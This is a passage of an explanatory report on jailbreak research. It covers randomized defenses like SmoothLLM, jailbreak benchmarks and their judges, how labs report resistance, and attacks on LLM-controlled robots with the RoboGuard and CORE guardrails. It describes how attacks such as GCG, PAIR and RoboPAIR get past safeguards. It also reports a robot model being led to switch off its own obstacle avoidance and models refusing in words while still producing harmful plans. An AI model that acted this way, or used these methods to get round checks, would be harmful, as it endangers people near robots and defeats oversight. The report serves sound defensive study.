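With patches, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten changes. The changes disrupted PAIR's prompts less than GCG's, which is consistent with SmoothLLM's weaker protection against PAIR in the original tests.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace k-instability with a looser condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. The new lower limit on α is the old formula multiplied by 1 − ε. Setting ε to zero gives the original certificate.

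In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a company accepts an ε of 5% and wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would stop 99.5% of attacks.

That figure is too optimistic, because the curve averages over many suffixes. An average ASR of 5% could mean that every suffix works on one damaged copy in 20, in which case voting removes almost all of the risk. But it could also mean that one suffix in 20 works on every copy, and then no number of copies helps against that suffix. An attacker would keep only the suffixes that work on every copy. To use the certificate safely, a company would need an estimate of ε for the sturdiest suffix an attacker could find, and the experiments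 don't provide one. They also didn't include attackers who adapt to the defense.

### Guarantees without an assumption about suffixes

Chen and colleagues calculated what randomized defenses can guarantee without assuming how fragile an attack is. They studied a safety detector, a language model instructed to label prompts as harmful or safe. The detector receives many randomly altered copies of each prompt.

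The simplest case shows why such guarantees are small. Suppose the software hides each token with probability β, and an attacker has changed d tokens of a harmful prompt. A copy of the attacked prompt is certain to look like a copy of the original only if all d changed tokens are hidden, which has a probability of β^d. If the detector flags a share p of the original's copies, it must therefore flag at least

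p − (1 − β^d)

of the attacked prompt's copies. At β = 0.1 and p = 1, the guaranteed share is 10% after one changed token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. None of these is close to a majority.

Chen and colleagues therefore set an extremely low threshold, so their detector flags a prompt if it would flag even about one in 22,000 altered copies. With random character changes like SmoothLLM's, the guarantee covered an average of 2.25 changed characters for Vicuna and 3.84 for GPT-4o. In a separate test that left the first ten tokens of each prompt unaltered, it covered 5.26 for Llama 3. Each certificate took a million samples. When the researchers raised the threshold to 10% for two methods that alter tokens, the average guarantee in their sample fell to zero.

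Part of this limit is unavoidable. Changing a few characters can make a harmful request harmless, and a good detector should then change its label. The researchers estimate that the harmful meaning survives only about four arbitrary character changes on average, so the result for GPT-4o is close to the highest that would be desirable. But a suffix leaves the request intact, and GCG's suffixes for Llama 2 averaged about 96 characters. SmoothLLM's certificate can cover suffixes of that length only under the assumption that they are fragile.

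The two guarantees also differ in that SmoothLLM's concerns the answer a user receives, while Chen and colleagues certify a detector's label. They describe how to extend their approach to answers but say that this may remain difficult in practice.

### Rewording the copies

Changing a tenth of the characters in a role-play jailbreak leaves the story readable, so there may be no realistic k at which the jailbreak fails. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% swaps, in the same audit that found erase-and-check ineffective against fluent jailbreaks. The average attack success rate was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without a defense.

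On one model, Phi-4, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that damaging a prompt makes it look less like the requests the model learned to refuse. This is plausible, because splitting tokens had a similar side effect on Vicuna in Maryland's tests. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but it was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

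SemanticSmooth, from a group that includes all four SmoothLLM authors, rewords the copies of the prompt instead of damaging them. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. A language model transforms each copy in a way that should preserve its meaning, and the results are then combined as in SmoothLLM. The seven transformations include correcting spelling, replacing words with synonyms, summarizing, paraphrasing and translating. A small trained network selects which one to use for each prompt.

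Rewording should remove a nonsensical suffix, much as paraphrasing did in Maryland's baseline tests, and because the model receives readable text, its answers should degrade less. The paper's 2024 preprint reports that, across three models and three automated attacks, SemanticSmooth balanced robustness and ordinary performance best among the defenses compared. Ji and colleagues also report strong robustness against jailbreaks written by people. However, SemanticSmooth has no certificate, so the evidence for it is entirely empirical.

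The audit by Pratap and colleagues found less encouraging results, with 192 of 1,200 attempts (16%) succeeding when the defense used seven reworded copies per prompt. The ASR rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite 4.1, although chance could explain both increases. The audit's description of its settings doesn't mention the trained network that chooses the transformations, so the full method might do better. But as with Maryland's paraphrasing defense, a faithful rewording preserves the harmful request, so the model still has to refuse it.

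## How should jailbreak results be measured and reported?

In the SmoothLLM tests, the GCG attack succeeded on 52% of requests to an undefended Llama 2. In a later study by several of the same researchers, it succeeded on only 3%. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, attribute GCG's lower success rates mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Their benchmark, a joint project of Penn, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, was a response to three faults in jailbreak research:

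- Researchers had no standard practice for testing jailbreaks.
- They calculated costs and success rates in ways that nobody could compare.
- Other groups often couldn't reproduce the results, because researchers withheld their prompts or code, or had tested commercial models that later changed.

### A common test

JailbreakBench includes 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Older collections contained duplicates and tasks that a text response could not accomplish, so the team checked that each behavior was unique and achievable, and wrote 55 of them itself.

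Each harmful behavior has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for the business model of a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A defense that blocks every mention of charity fraud would stop the first but also wrongly block the second. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even without a defense, while Vicuna refused 9%, so some of Llama 2's resistance to jailbreaks may just reflect a general tendency to refuse.

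The benchmark also fixes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the chat template that formats the conversation, and the length of the answers, because changing any of these can affect the result. Researchers who submit an attack must state whether it used white-box access, black-box access or transfer from another model.

The benchmark records how many queries an attack uses as well as how often it succeeds. PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests to Vicuna with an average of 34 queries, while GCG succeeded on 80% with about 256,000. Two automated attacks, Penn's PAIR and Maryland's BEAST, showed that testing could require few resources. Query counts can still mislead. Another attack averaged two queries on Vicuna, but that figure left out the queries its designers had used to prepare it.

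A public repository stores the submitted prompts, the models' answers, the judge's verdicts and the settings, and a leaderboard compares the results. Saving the prompts matters because websites that collected jailbreaks have gone offline, and saving the answers matters because companies change their models. For example, one popular jailbreak worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna but none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had already blocked it.

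Chao and colleagues first tested defenses with prompts that had worked on undefended models, which made the test easy because the attacks didn't take the defenses into account. Erase-and-check lowered PAIR's success rate to 2% or less on all four models, but the strongest attack still succeeded on 8% to 25% of requests. The researchers warned that a proper evaluation needs adaptive attacks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) has since shown that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass published defenses.

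### Choosing a judge

To choose a common judge, the team compared six candidates on 300 answers, of which 200 came from jailbreak attempts and 100 were harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Three experts, who agreed about 95% of the time, decided by majority vote which answers were jailbreaks.

The published error rates imply that 110 of the 300 answers (37%) were jailbreaks. The last column of the table shows the attack success rate (ASR) each judge would have reported for the same answers, calculated from its errors.

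| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |

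The team chose Llama 3 70B as the official judge. GPT-4 was about as accurate, but it cost more and OpenAI could change it at any time, while anyone can keep a copy of an open model. Researchers may not use the official judge when they develop an attack or defense for submission, since they could end up optimizing for its mistakes.

The list of refusal phrases did worst, although many earlier studies, including the GCG tests of SmoothLLM, had used one.

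### How a judge's errors change the result

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are truly harmful. A judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore counts 18 real jailbreaks and 8 false ones, and the reported ASR is 26% instead of 20%. In general,

reported ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where a is the true ASR, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. If a perfect defense then stopped every attack, this judge would still report an ASR of 10%.

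Someone who knows the judge's error rates can solve for the true value:

a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this gives (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. But the correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new answers as on the ones used to test it. JailbreakBench's results show that these rates can differ. At an FPR of 11.6%, the judge should have flagged about 12 of 100 harmless answers, but it flagged none of Llama 2's answers to PAIR. Plain refusals are easy to recognize, so a judge makes most of its mistakes on more ambiguous answers, which some attacks produce much more often than others.

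Newer studies have found even larger effects. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. An attack that relies on translation had an average ASR of 96.0% when answers were checked against a list of refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when a language model also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. Of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers read, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

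When a language model is the judge, the choice of model also affects the result. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions the same and changed only the judge model. The reported ASR of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%.

Their own method has a model read only the answer and infer what request it would satisfy. It then checks whether the inferred request matches the original better than it matches several similar decoys. This narrowed the range for the same attack from 82 percentage points to 12. But the method misses some real jailbreaks, particularly when an answer is harmful but incomplete.

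A strict judge can miss real jailbreaks. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of judging answers on the same data. StrongREJECT's method, whose criteria Nguyen and colleagues' language-model judge followed, caught only 25.7% of the successful jailbreaks. The method from another benchmark, JailbreakRadar, caught 98.6%, but only 29.1% of the answers it flagged were real jailbreaks. The 2.7% figure for the translation attack may therefore be too low, even though 96.0% is clearly far too high.

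### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. None of the judges counted a success when the model answered each request once, but when it answered each one 100 times, the language-model judge counted at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of the selected answers were incoherent or unrelated, so 50% is a rough figure, but it suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

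The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, one attack initially led another by 32 percentage points. It trailed by 50 points after the researchers allowed both attacks up to five answers per request and simplified its search.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they describe the same kind of quantity and the judge measures that quantity accurately. They compare this to a medical trial, where nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years with the old one. Statistical tests can show whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, but they can't make different quantities comparable.

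In an example from *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), the developers of one attack reported a success rate of 82.2% on AdvBench requests to GPT-4, and those of another reported 88.0% on JailbreakBench requests to GPT-4o. These numbers don't show which attack is stronger, because both the requests and the models differ.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success explicitly, give each attack the same number of answers, test the judge against human labels and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Reporting how failures accumulate is especially useful to a company, because an attacker can keep trying.

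### Should researchers publish working jailbreaks?

Chao and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing the prompts. Most attack code was already public, so attackers could produce similar prompts themselves. People could already use search engines to find most of the information the prompts requested. And developers could train models on the published jailbreaks to make them more resistant. The team shared its results with leading AI companies before publication. Within two months of the first release, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, were using parts of the benchmark.

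The main objections come from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer can train a model on public prompts, or tune it to satisfy a public judge, to raise its score without making it more robust. Published prompts can also help attackers, especially against open models, whose developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

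MLCommons withheld its attack prompts, the names of the attacks and the models that make up its judge, though authorized auditors can examine them. It published its scoring rules, its judge's error rates and a general classification of attacks.

The case for publishing everything is weaker than it was in 2024, though both sides have a point. The argument about search engines depends on models telling attackers little that they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and this becomes less true as models improve. Old prompts for old models are still fairly safe to share and useful for checking earlier research. Secrecy also causes problems, because outsiders can't investigate why a hidden judge makes mistakes.

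There are intermediate options. According to Maple and colleagues, the SORRY-Bench benchmark restricts access to its prompts and numbers each version, while JBDistill generates new prompts so developers can't simply train on the old ones.

### What newer benchmarks measure

The original JailbreakBench test covered four models, Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results are of little use for judging current AI. It isn't clear whether anyone still updates the leaderboard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means its scores no longer separate the best systems. *Jailbreak Foundry* points out the more general problem that fixed benchmarks don't include attacks published after their release.

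The MLCommons benchmark scores answers differently from JailbreakBench. Its judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2. "Enablement" measures how much the answer helps someone carry out a harmful act, and "legitimization" measures how far it treats the act as acceptable. An answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. In most categories, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so the final violation rate still includes answers that endorse harm without enabling it.

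The benchmark also sends each request without an attack, to show how much harm the attack added. Across eight open models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. The increase was largest for violent crimes, from 1.6% to 16.7%. Three large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests.

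The judge is a serious weakness. On 859 answers with human labels, it missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers. By the formula above, those error rates would produce an ASR of at least 37.9% whatever the true rate was, about twice the benchmark's result. The error rates must therefore have been lower on the full set of answers, perhaps because it contained more plain refusals. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and put more trust in comparisons between models.

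The MLCommons results, like JailbreakBench's, cover only single prompts. Conversations with many turns give an attacker more chances, and agents that use tools need a different definition of success. WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, measures separately how often an attack diverts the agent from its task and how often the agent completes what the attacker wanted, a difference that a single ASR would hide.

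### How laboratories report resistance

AI companies often report how long experts tried to break a model, as Anthropic did with its 1,700 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The institute also developed a jailbreak for single prompts on Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Hours are easy to understand, but they depend on the testers' skill and tools, so they are hard to compare between companies.

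In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organization FAR.AI instead estimates what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every field tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Readers can use these prices to compare models from different companies, but the prices apply only to FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker might spend less.

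The difficulty of finding a jailbreak doesn't show how much damage it could do. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon and other companies reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes a dispute over how serious the jailbreak was, in which Anthropic called it potentially narrow.

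*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic published a draft severity scale early the next month. Anthropic would rate each cybersecurity jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before anyone else could find it, would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

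This approach can prevent alarm over harmless answers. For example, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company found that the model hadn't produced some of the answers and that the others contained only general public information. But a severity rating gives the company that assigns it more room for judgment than a simple count does. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which leaves open whether testers found less severe ones.

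Outside testers can check such statements only if they have access to the models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let the UK institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

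## What changes when a language model controls a robot?

Jailbreak benchmarks count harmful answers, which usually do damage only if someone acts on them. When a language model controls a robot, the robot acts on the answer. In 2024, researchers at Penn got three such systems to comply with dangerous requests in every attempt. They then developed RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan against safety rules before the robot carries it out.

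### From a request to a movement

Some developers train a model to turn instructions directly into motor commands. Penn's work mostly concerns another design, in which the language model only plans the robot's actions. The developer gives the model a list of functions the robot can perform, such as "goto" and "inspect", and the model responds to a request with a series of function calls. Ordinary control software then steers the robot.

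The model also needs a description of the robot's surroundings. In the Penn group's system, mapping software produces a list of regions, the objects in them and the paths between regions. If a user asks whether the office printer is on, the model can find the office and the printer in this list and reply with goto(office) and inspect(printer).

### The RoboPAIR tests

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) adapted the chatbot attack PAIR to robots and called the result RoboPAIR. They chose seven dangerous tasks for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each task five times. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts on each system succeeded.

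| System | Attacker's access | Plain request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, NVIDIA's self-driving model | Full (white-box) | 5 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics | Partial | 1 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2, a robot dog from Unitree Robotics | Prompts only (black-box) | 3 | 17 | 35 |

The systems refused most direct requests for harmful acts, so their models had some safety training, but it gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack. PAIR did much worse than RoboPAIR, partly because it often elicited a description of the harmful act instead of commands the robot could run.

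The three results vary in strength as evidence of physical danger. The Go2 performed the movements, while Dolphins only wrote driving plans for short video clips. An attacker would need physical access to the Jackal or the Go2. The researchers judged that none of the systems could yet reason well enough to pose a catastrophic risk. The tests used GPT-4o in the Jackal and apparently GPT-3.5 in the Go2, which are both old models now, so the 100% success rate is not an estimate for robots sold in 2026.

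Newer models have also done badly in tests with a different focus. Researchers at King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon studied how models behave when a robot has access to personal facts about someone, such as their religion or nationality. Lindahl (2025) reported that every model approved at least one command that could result in serious harm.

The Penn group sent a draft of the RoboPAIR study to the three manufacturers and to leading AI companies before publishing it. Wojcik (2024), in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, wrote that Penn was working with the companies to improve their safety testing. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, reported that the manufacturers did not reply to IEEE Spectrum's requests for comment, so it is unclear what they changed.

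### Why a chatbot's safeguards are not enough

Whether a robot can safely follow a command usually depends on its surroundings, whereas a chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks or where they are. "Walk forward one meter" is harmless in an empty room but dangerous at the top of a staircase. Pappas gave Penn Engineering the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand.

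A filter that checks only the prompt can't distinguish these situations. Checking the answer may not help either, because a dangerous plan can be a short list of ordinary movements. Voting on several answers, as SmoothLLM does, has the same problem if every answer looks harmless.

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes cases in which a model refuses a request in words but still produces a plan that the robot can run. A judge that looks for refusal phrases, which is already unreliable for chatbots, would count these cases as safe.

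Conventional safety systems prevent only some of the harm a jailbroken robot can do. Obstacle avoidance can prevent a collision, but it doesn't stop a robot from parking in front of a fire exit. It also has to be something the language model can't turn off. In one of the Go2 tests, a jailbreak got the model to switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, and the robot would then walk into anything in its path.

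### How RoboGuard works

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, put a separate check between the language model and the robot. Before the robot starts work, its operator gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's functions and a few general rules, such as "do not harm others" and "don't block exits". While the robot is working, RoboGuard has two stages:

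1. A second language model reads the rules and the current map, reasons step by step about how the rules apply, and writes them as formal constraints. The researchers call it the "root-of-trust" model.
2. Planning software compares these constraints with the plan from the robot's own model. It is meant to return a plan that obeys every constraint and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original.

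The root-of-trust model never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak that causes the first model to propose a dangerous plan cannot directly influence whether the second model accepts the plan. Safety training lacks this separation, because the same model processes the attacker's argument and either complies or refuses.

### Changing a plan

The constraints use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It has symbols for "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). Because the language is exact, software can check a plan against a constraint without relying on a language model.

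For example, suppose a robot in a hallway has to inspect some boxes in a storeroom. It can reach the storeroom through an office or through the area around a fire exit. Someone has left a cart at the exit, and a robot there would block it completely. From the rule about exits, the root-of-trust model writes the constraint

G ¬exit,

where "exit" is true whenever the robot is in the area around the exit. The constraint means that the robot must never enter that area.

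The robot's own model proposes going through the exit area, which in the same notation is

F(exit ∧ F(storeroom ∧ F inspect)).

This means that the robot eventually reaches the exit area, later the storeroom, and later still inspects the boxes. No plan can satisfy both formulas, because one requires a visit to the exit area and the other forbids it. The closest safe plan drops that visit and keeps the rest:

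| Step | Proposed plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hallway | Hallway |
| 1 | Exit area (forbidden) | Office |
| 2 | Storeroom | Storeroom |
| 3 | Inspect the boxes | Inspect the boxes |

If the map showed no exit on the shorter route, this constraint would not apply and the original plan would pass unchanged. If the user had asked the robot to park in front of the exit, the task would have no safe version and the robot would have to leave it undone.

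The detour shows what the method aims for, but the algorithm that Ravichandran and colleagues give simply replaces a plan that breaks the rules with the safety specification alone. The robot then obeys the constraints but may not complete the harmless part of its task.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, using RoboPAIR as the main attack. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, according to the 2025 preprint. The project page for the journal version, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), gives the reduced share as below 3%. They found no loss of performance on safe plans.

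The defense also held up against adaptive attacks, and it worked significantly better when the root-of-trust model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints. It achieved a much larger improvement than SmoothLLM did against PAIR's fluent prompts on chatbots. However, the same group designed both the attack and the defense, so an independent test would be valuable. Even at a 2.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 28 independent attempts.

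### Where RoboGuard can fail

The planning software can guarantee that a plan obeys the constraints, but not that the constraints are right. If the mapping software misses a person lying on the floor, the root-of-trust model lacks the information to write a constraint about that person. RoboGuard resembles erase-and-check in this respect, because the erase-and-check certificate is only as reliable as its safety filter.

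The written rules can also be incomplete. An operator who mentions people and exits but forgets chemicals relies on the root-of-trust model to interpret "do not harm others" broadly enough. If the rules are very broad, however, the robot may refuse useful work. The root-of-trust model is separated from the user's prompt but not protected from false information in the map, so an attacker who can tamper with the map or deceive the robot's sensors might still influence the constraints.

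RoboGuard also needs a plan it can translate into logic. A model that sends commands directly to the motors doesn't provide a list of steps to check, and even an approved step such as goto(office) doesn't specify how fast the robot moves or how close it passes to someone.

### Finding the rules in camera images

Several of the same researchers addressed some of these problems with a system called CORE, described in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026). In CORE, a model that understands images infers the rules from the robot's camera, without a map made in advance. If the camera shows a wet-floor sign, for example, the model might mark the area around the sign as unsafe. Other software finds the sign in the image and transfers the unsafe area to a grid of the floor.

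CORE then limits the robot's movement instead of editing its plan. If h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, the controller enforces

rate of change of h ≥ −0.25h.

The robot can approach the edge at no more than 0.5 meters per second when it is 2 meters away, and 0.1 meters per second when it is 0.4 meters away. It therefore slows down as it gets closer and doesn't cross the edge, as long as the edge's location is correct. The controller otherwise changes the robot's intended movement as little as possible.

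The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, and on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot. In the unsafe tasks, the robot's goal would lead it into danger, for example past a line of traffic cones. In the safe tasks, CORE was supposed to let the robot continue.

| Method | Unsafe tasks prevented | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, simulation | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
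| Rules written in advance, simulation | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, simulation | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CORE, Spot | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The rules in the second row, which a language model wrote before seeing the surroundings, worked only in obvious cases such as prominent hazard signs. So general rules seem of little use until something connects them to the scene.

In simulation, CORE's model sometimes recognized a hazard too late, and noise in the depth measurements could create false obstacles that blocked a safe route. On Spot, the model once wrote an overly cautious rule that stopped the robot from completing a safe task. The other failures came from misidentifying objects or putting the unsafe area in the wrong place. The controller that enforces the rules caused none of the failures. The model took about 4.1 seconds per image, and a robot moving at half a meter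 per second travels about 2 meters in that time.

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys would stay out of unsafe areas. The guarantee depends on how reliably the model detects hazards, which they estimated from 100 images of their own test settings. The model's error rate could be different in a new building, and the guarantee still allows up to one unsafe journey in ten, which is far too many for a hospital. The trials did not include deliberate attempts to fool the camera, such as the printed patterns that Maryland researchers used against object detectors.

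### Adding more layers

Some dangers depend on the order of actions rather than on any single action. A robot may reasonably turn on a stove or leave the kitchen, but it shouldn't leave while the stove is on. *RoboSafe* (2025), a guardrail from another group, keeps a record of recent actions and checks it against rules about timing and order. If the next action would break a rule, the robot has to make a new plan.

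*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes three questions about a robot's action: whether it is physically safe, whether it suits the situation, and whether it matches people's intentions and norms. CORE's speed limit addresses physical safety and its inferred rules address whether an action suits the situation, so a robot may need several kinds of check.

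The Penn group reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which calls for layered safeguards that take context into account. It recommends explicit rules in the model's standing instructions, checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data about which actions are safe. Co-author Fazl Barez of Oxford also wants protection that works when the AI is wrong. His *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. These would not stop a robot from spying on someone, but they would limit injuries even if every language model in the system failed.

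### Safety standards

Traditional standards for industrial robots rely on engineers knowing a machine's path in advance, so that they can put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. Engineers can't know the path in advance if the robot plans its movements in response to a spoken request. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies covered physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and falls, and fewer covered cybersecurity.

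In August 2026, China published a draft plan to write at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover subjects including capability tests, safety governance and ethical requirements. It is too early to know whether they will require resistance to jailbreaks. A government program that began in June aims to have the robots in regular use in selected settings, with the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units, by the end of 2026, before the target date for the standards.

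Liability is also unsettled. If a jailbroken robot injures someone, the user, the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the model could be held responsible. Barez notes that existing product-liability and consumer-protection laws have not been tested in such cases, and argues that companies will keep prioritizing fast deployment over careful engineering until regulators assign responsibility.

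## Where is the work based, and who has used it?

Maryland and Penn each have a center for trustworthy AI that connects research groups and gives them some funding. Both centers cover much more than robustness. Maryland leads the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), which depends on one large federal award. Penn Engineering has the ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness), which supports doctoral students with money from Amazon.

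### TRAILS at Maryland

TRAILS began in May 2023 with $20 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Maryland's partners are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. According to HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, the award runs from June 2023 to May 2028, and the government had committed about $17.2 million by September 2025.

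The institute mainly aims to give people affected by AI a larger role in designing and governing it. Its research covers public participation, technical methods, how people make sense of AI, and governance. Robustness is part of the technical research, and the award description mentions it once, in a phrase about tools. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) named Tom Goldstein as leader of the technical research and said that NIST would help develop benchmarks, test beds and certification methods.

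The institute's small grants for new projects show similar priorities. In July 2025, TRAILS (2025) announced seven grants totaling just over $750,000. Two funded searches for weaknesses in language models. One team was building open-source tools for auditing models, and another planned competitions in which the public would search for vulnerabilities.

In August 2026, TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five more projects. The most technical one aims to help drones cope with changing light and unexpected obstacles rather than deliberate attacks. The other four study trust after AI failures, the language people use about AI, training for public health workers, and local government policy. These grants are a small share of the $20 million, but together with the award description they suggest that robustness is a minor part of the program.

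### ASSET at Penn

Penn Engineering founded the ASSET Center in the summer of 2022 under Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist who studies how to prove that software is correct. By November 2023 it had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students, according to the center. It works as a network, with workshops, small grants and a program in which people from industry mentor students.

The ASSET Center's first area of focus was medicine. In *About ASSET*, Alur explains that a patient may care most about the safety of a device that delivers drugs automatically, while a doctor may care more about understanding the reasons for a diagnosis. In 2024 the center gave grants to six projects on trustworthy AI in medicine.

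Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing company, pays for the center's doctoral fellowships. It gave $700,000 for ten students in 2024, according to Penn's Computational Social Listening Lab (2024), and $840,000 for twelve in 2026.

Two of the 2026 fellows work with professors who developed SmoothLLM. Cassandra Goldberg, a student of Eric Wong, studies how models represent concepts internally. Shayan Kiyani, advised by Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, works on measuring uncertainty in generative AI and making decisions under that uncertainty. Alur said the ASSET Center chose the 2026 fellows to explore newer systems, including AI agents. Wong received an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization.

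Penn joined another AI center in July 2026. The University of Delaware leads the new institute, which has $21.5 million from NSF over five years and will study how AI can work alongside clinicians, according to Penn Today's *Penn partners in new National Science Foundation AI Institute for Human-AI Cooperation*. The institute is separate from ASSET and focuses on health care, so it may do little for research on attacks.

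### Who pays for a paper

A single study often has many sponsors. The 2025 Maryland paper on adversarial paraphrasing, by Cheng and colleagues, acknowledges nine sources of support:

- Three are NSF awards, one of which is TRAILS.
- Four are military: a Navy award for young researchers, an Army award for early-career researchers, another Army grant, and a grant from a Defense Department program for university research.
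- Two are companies, Meta and the bank Capital One.

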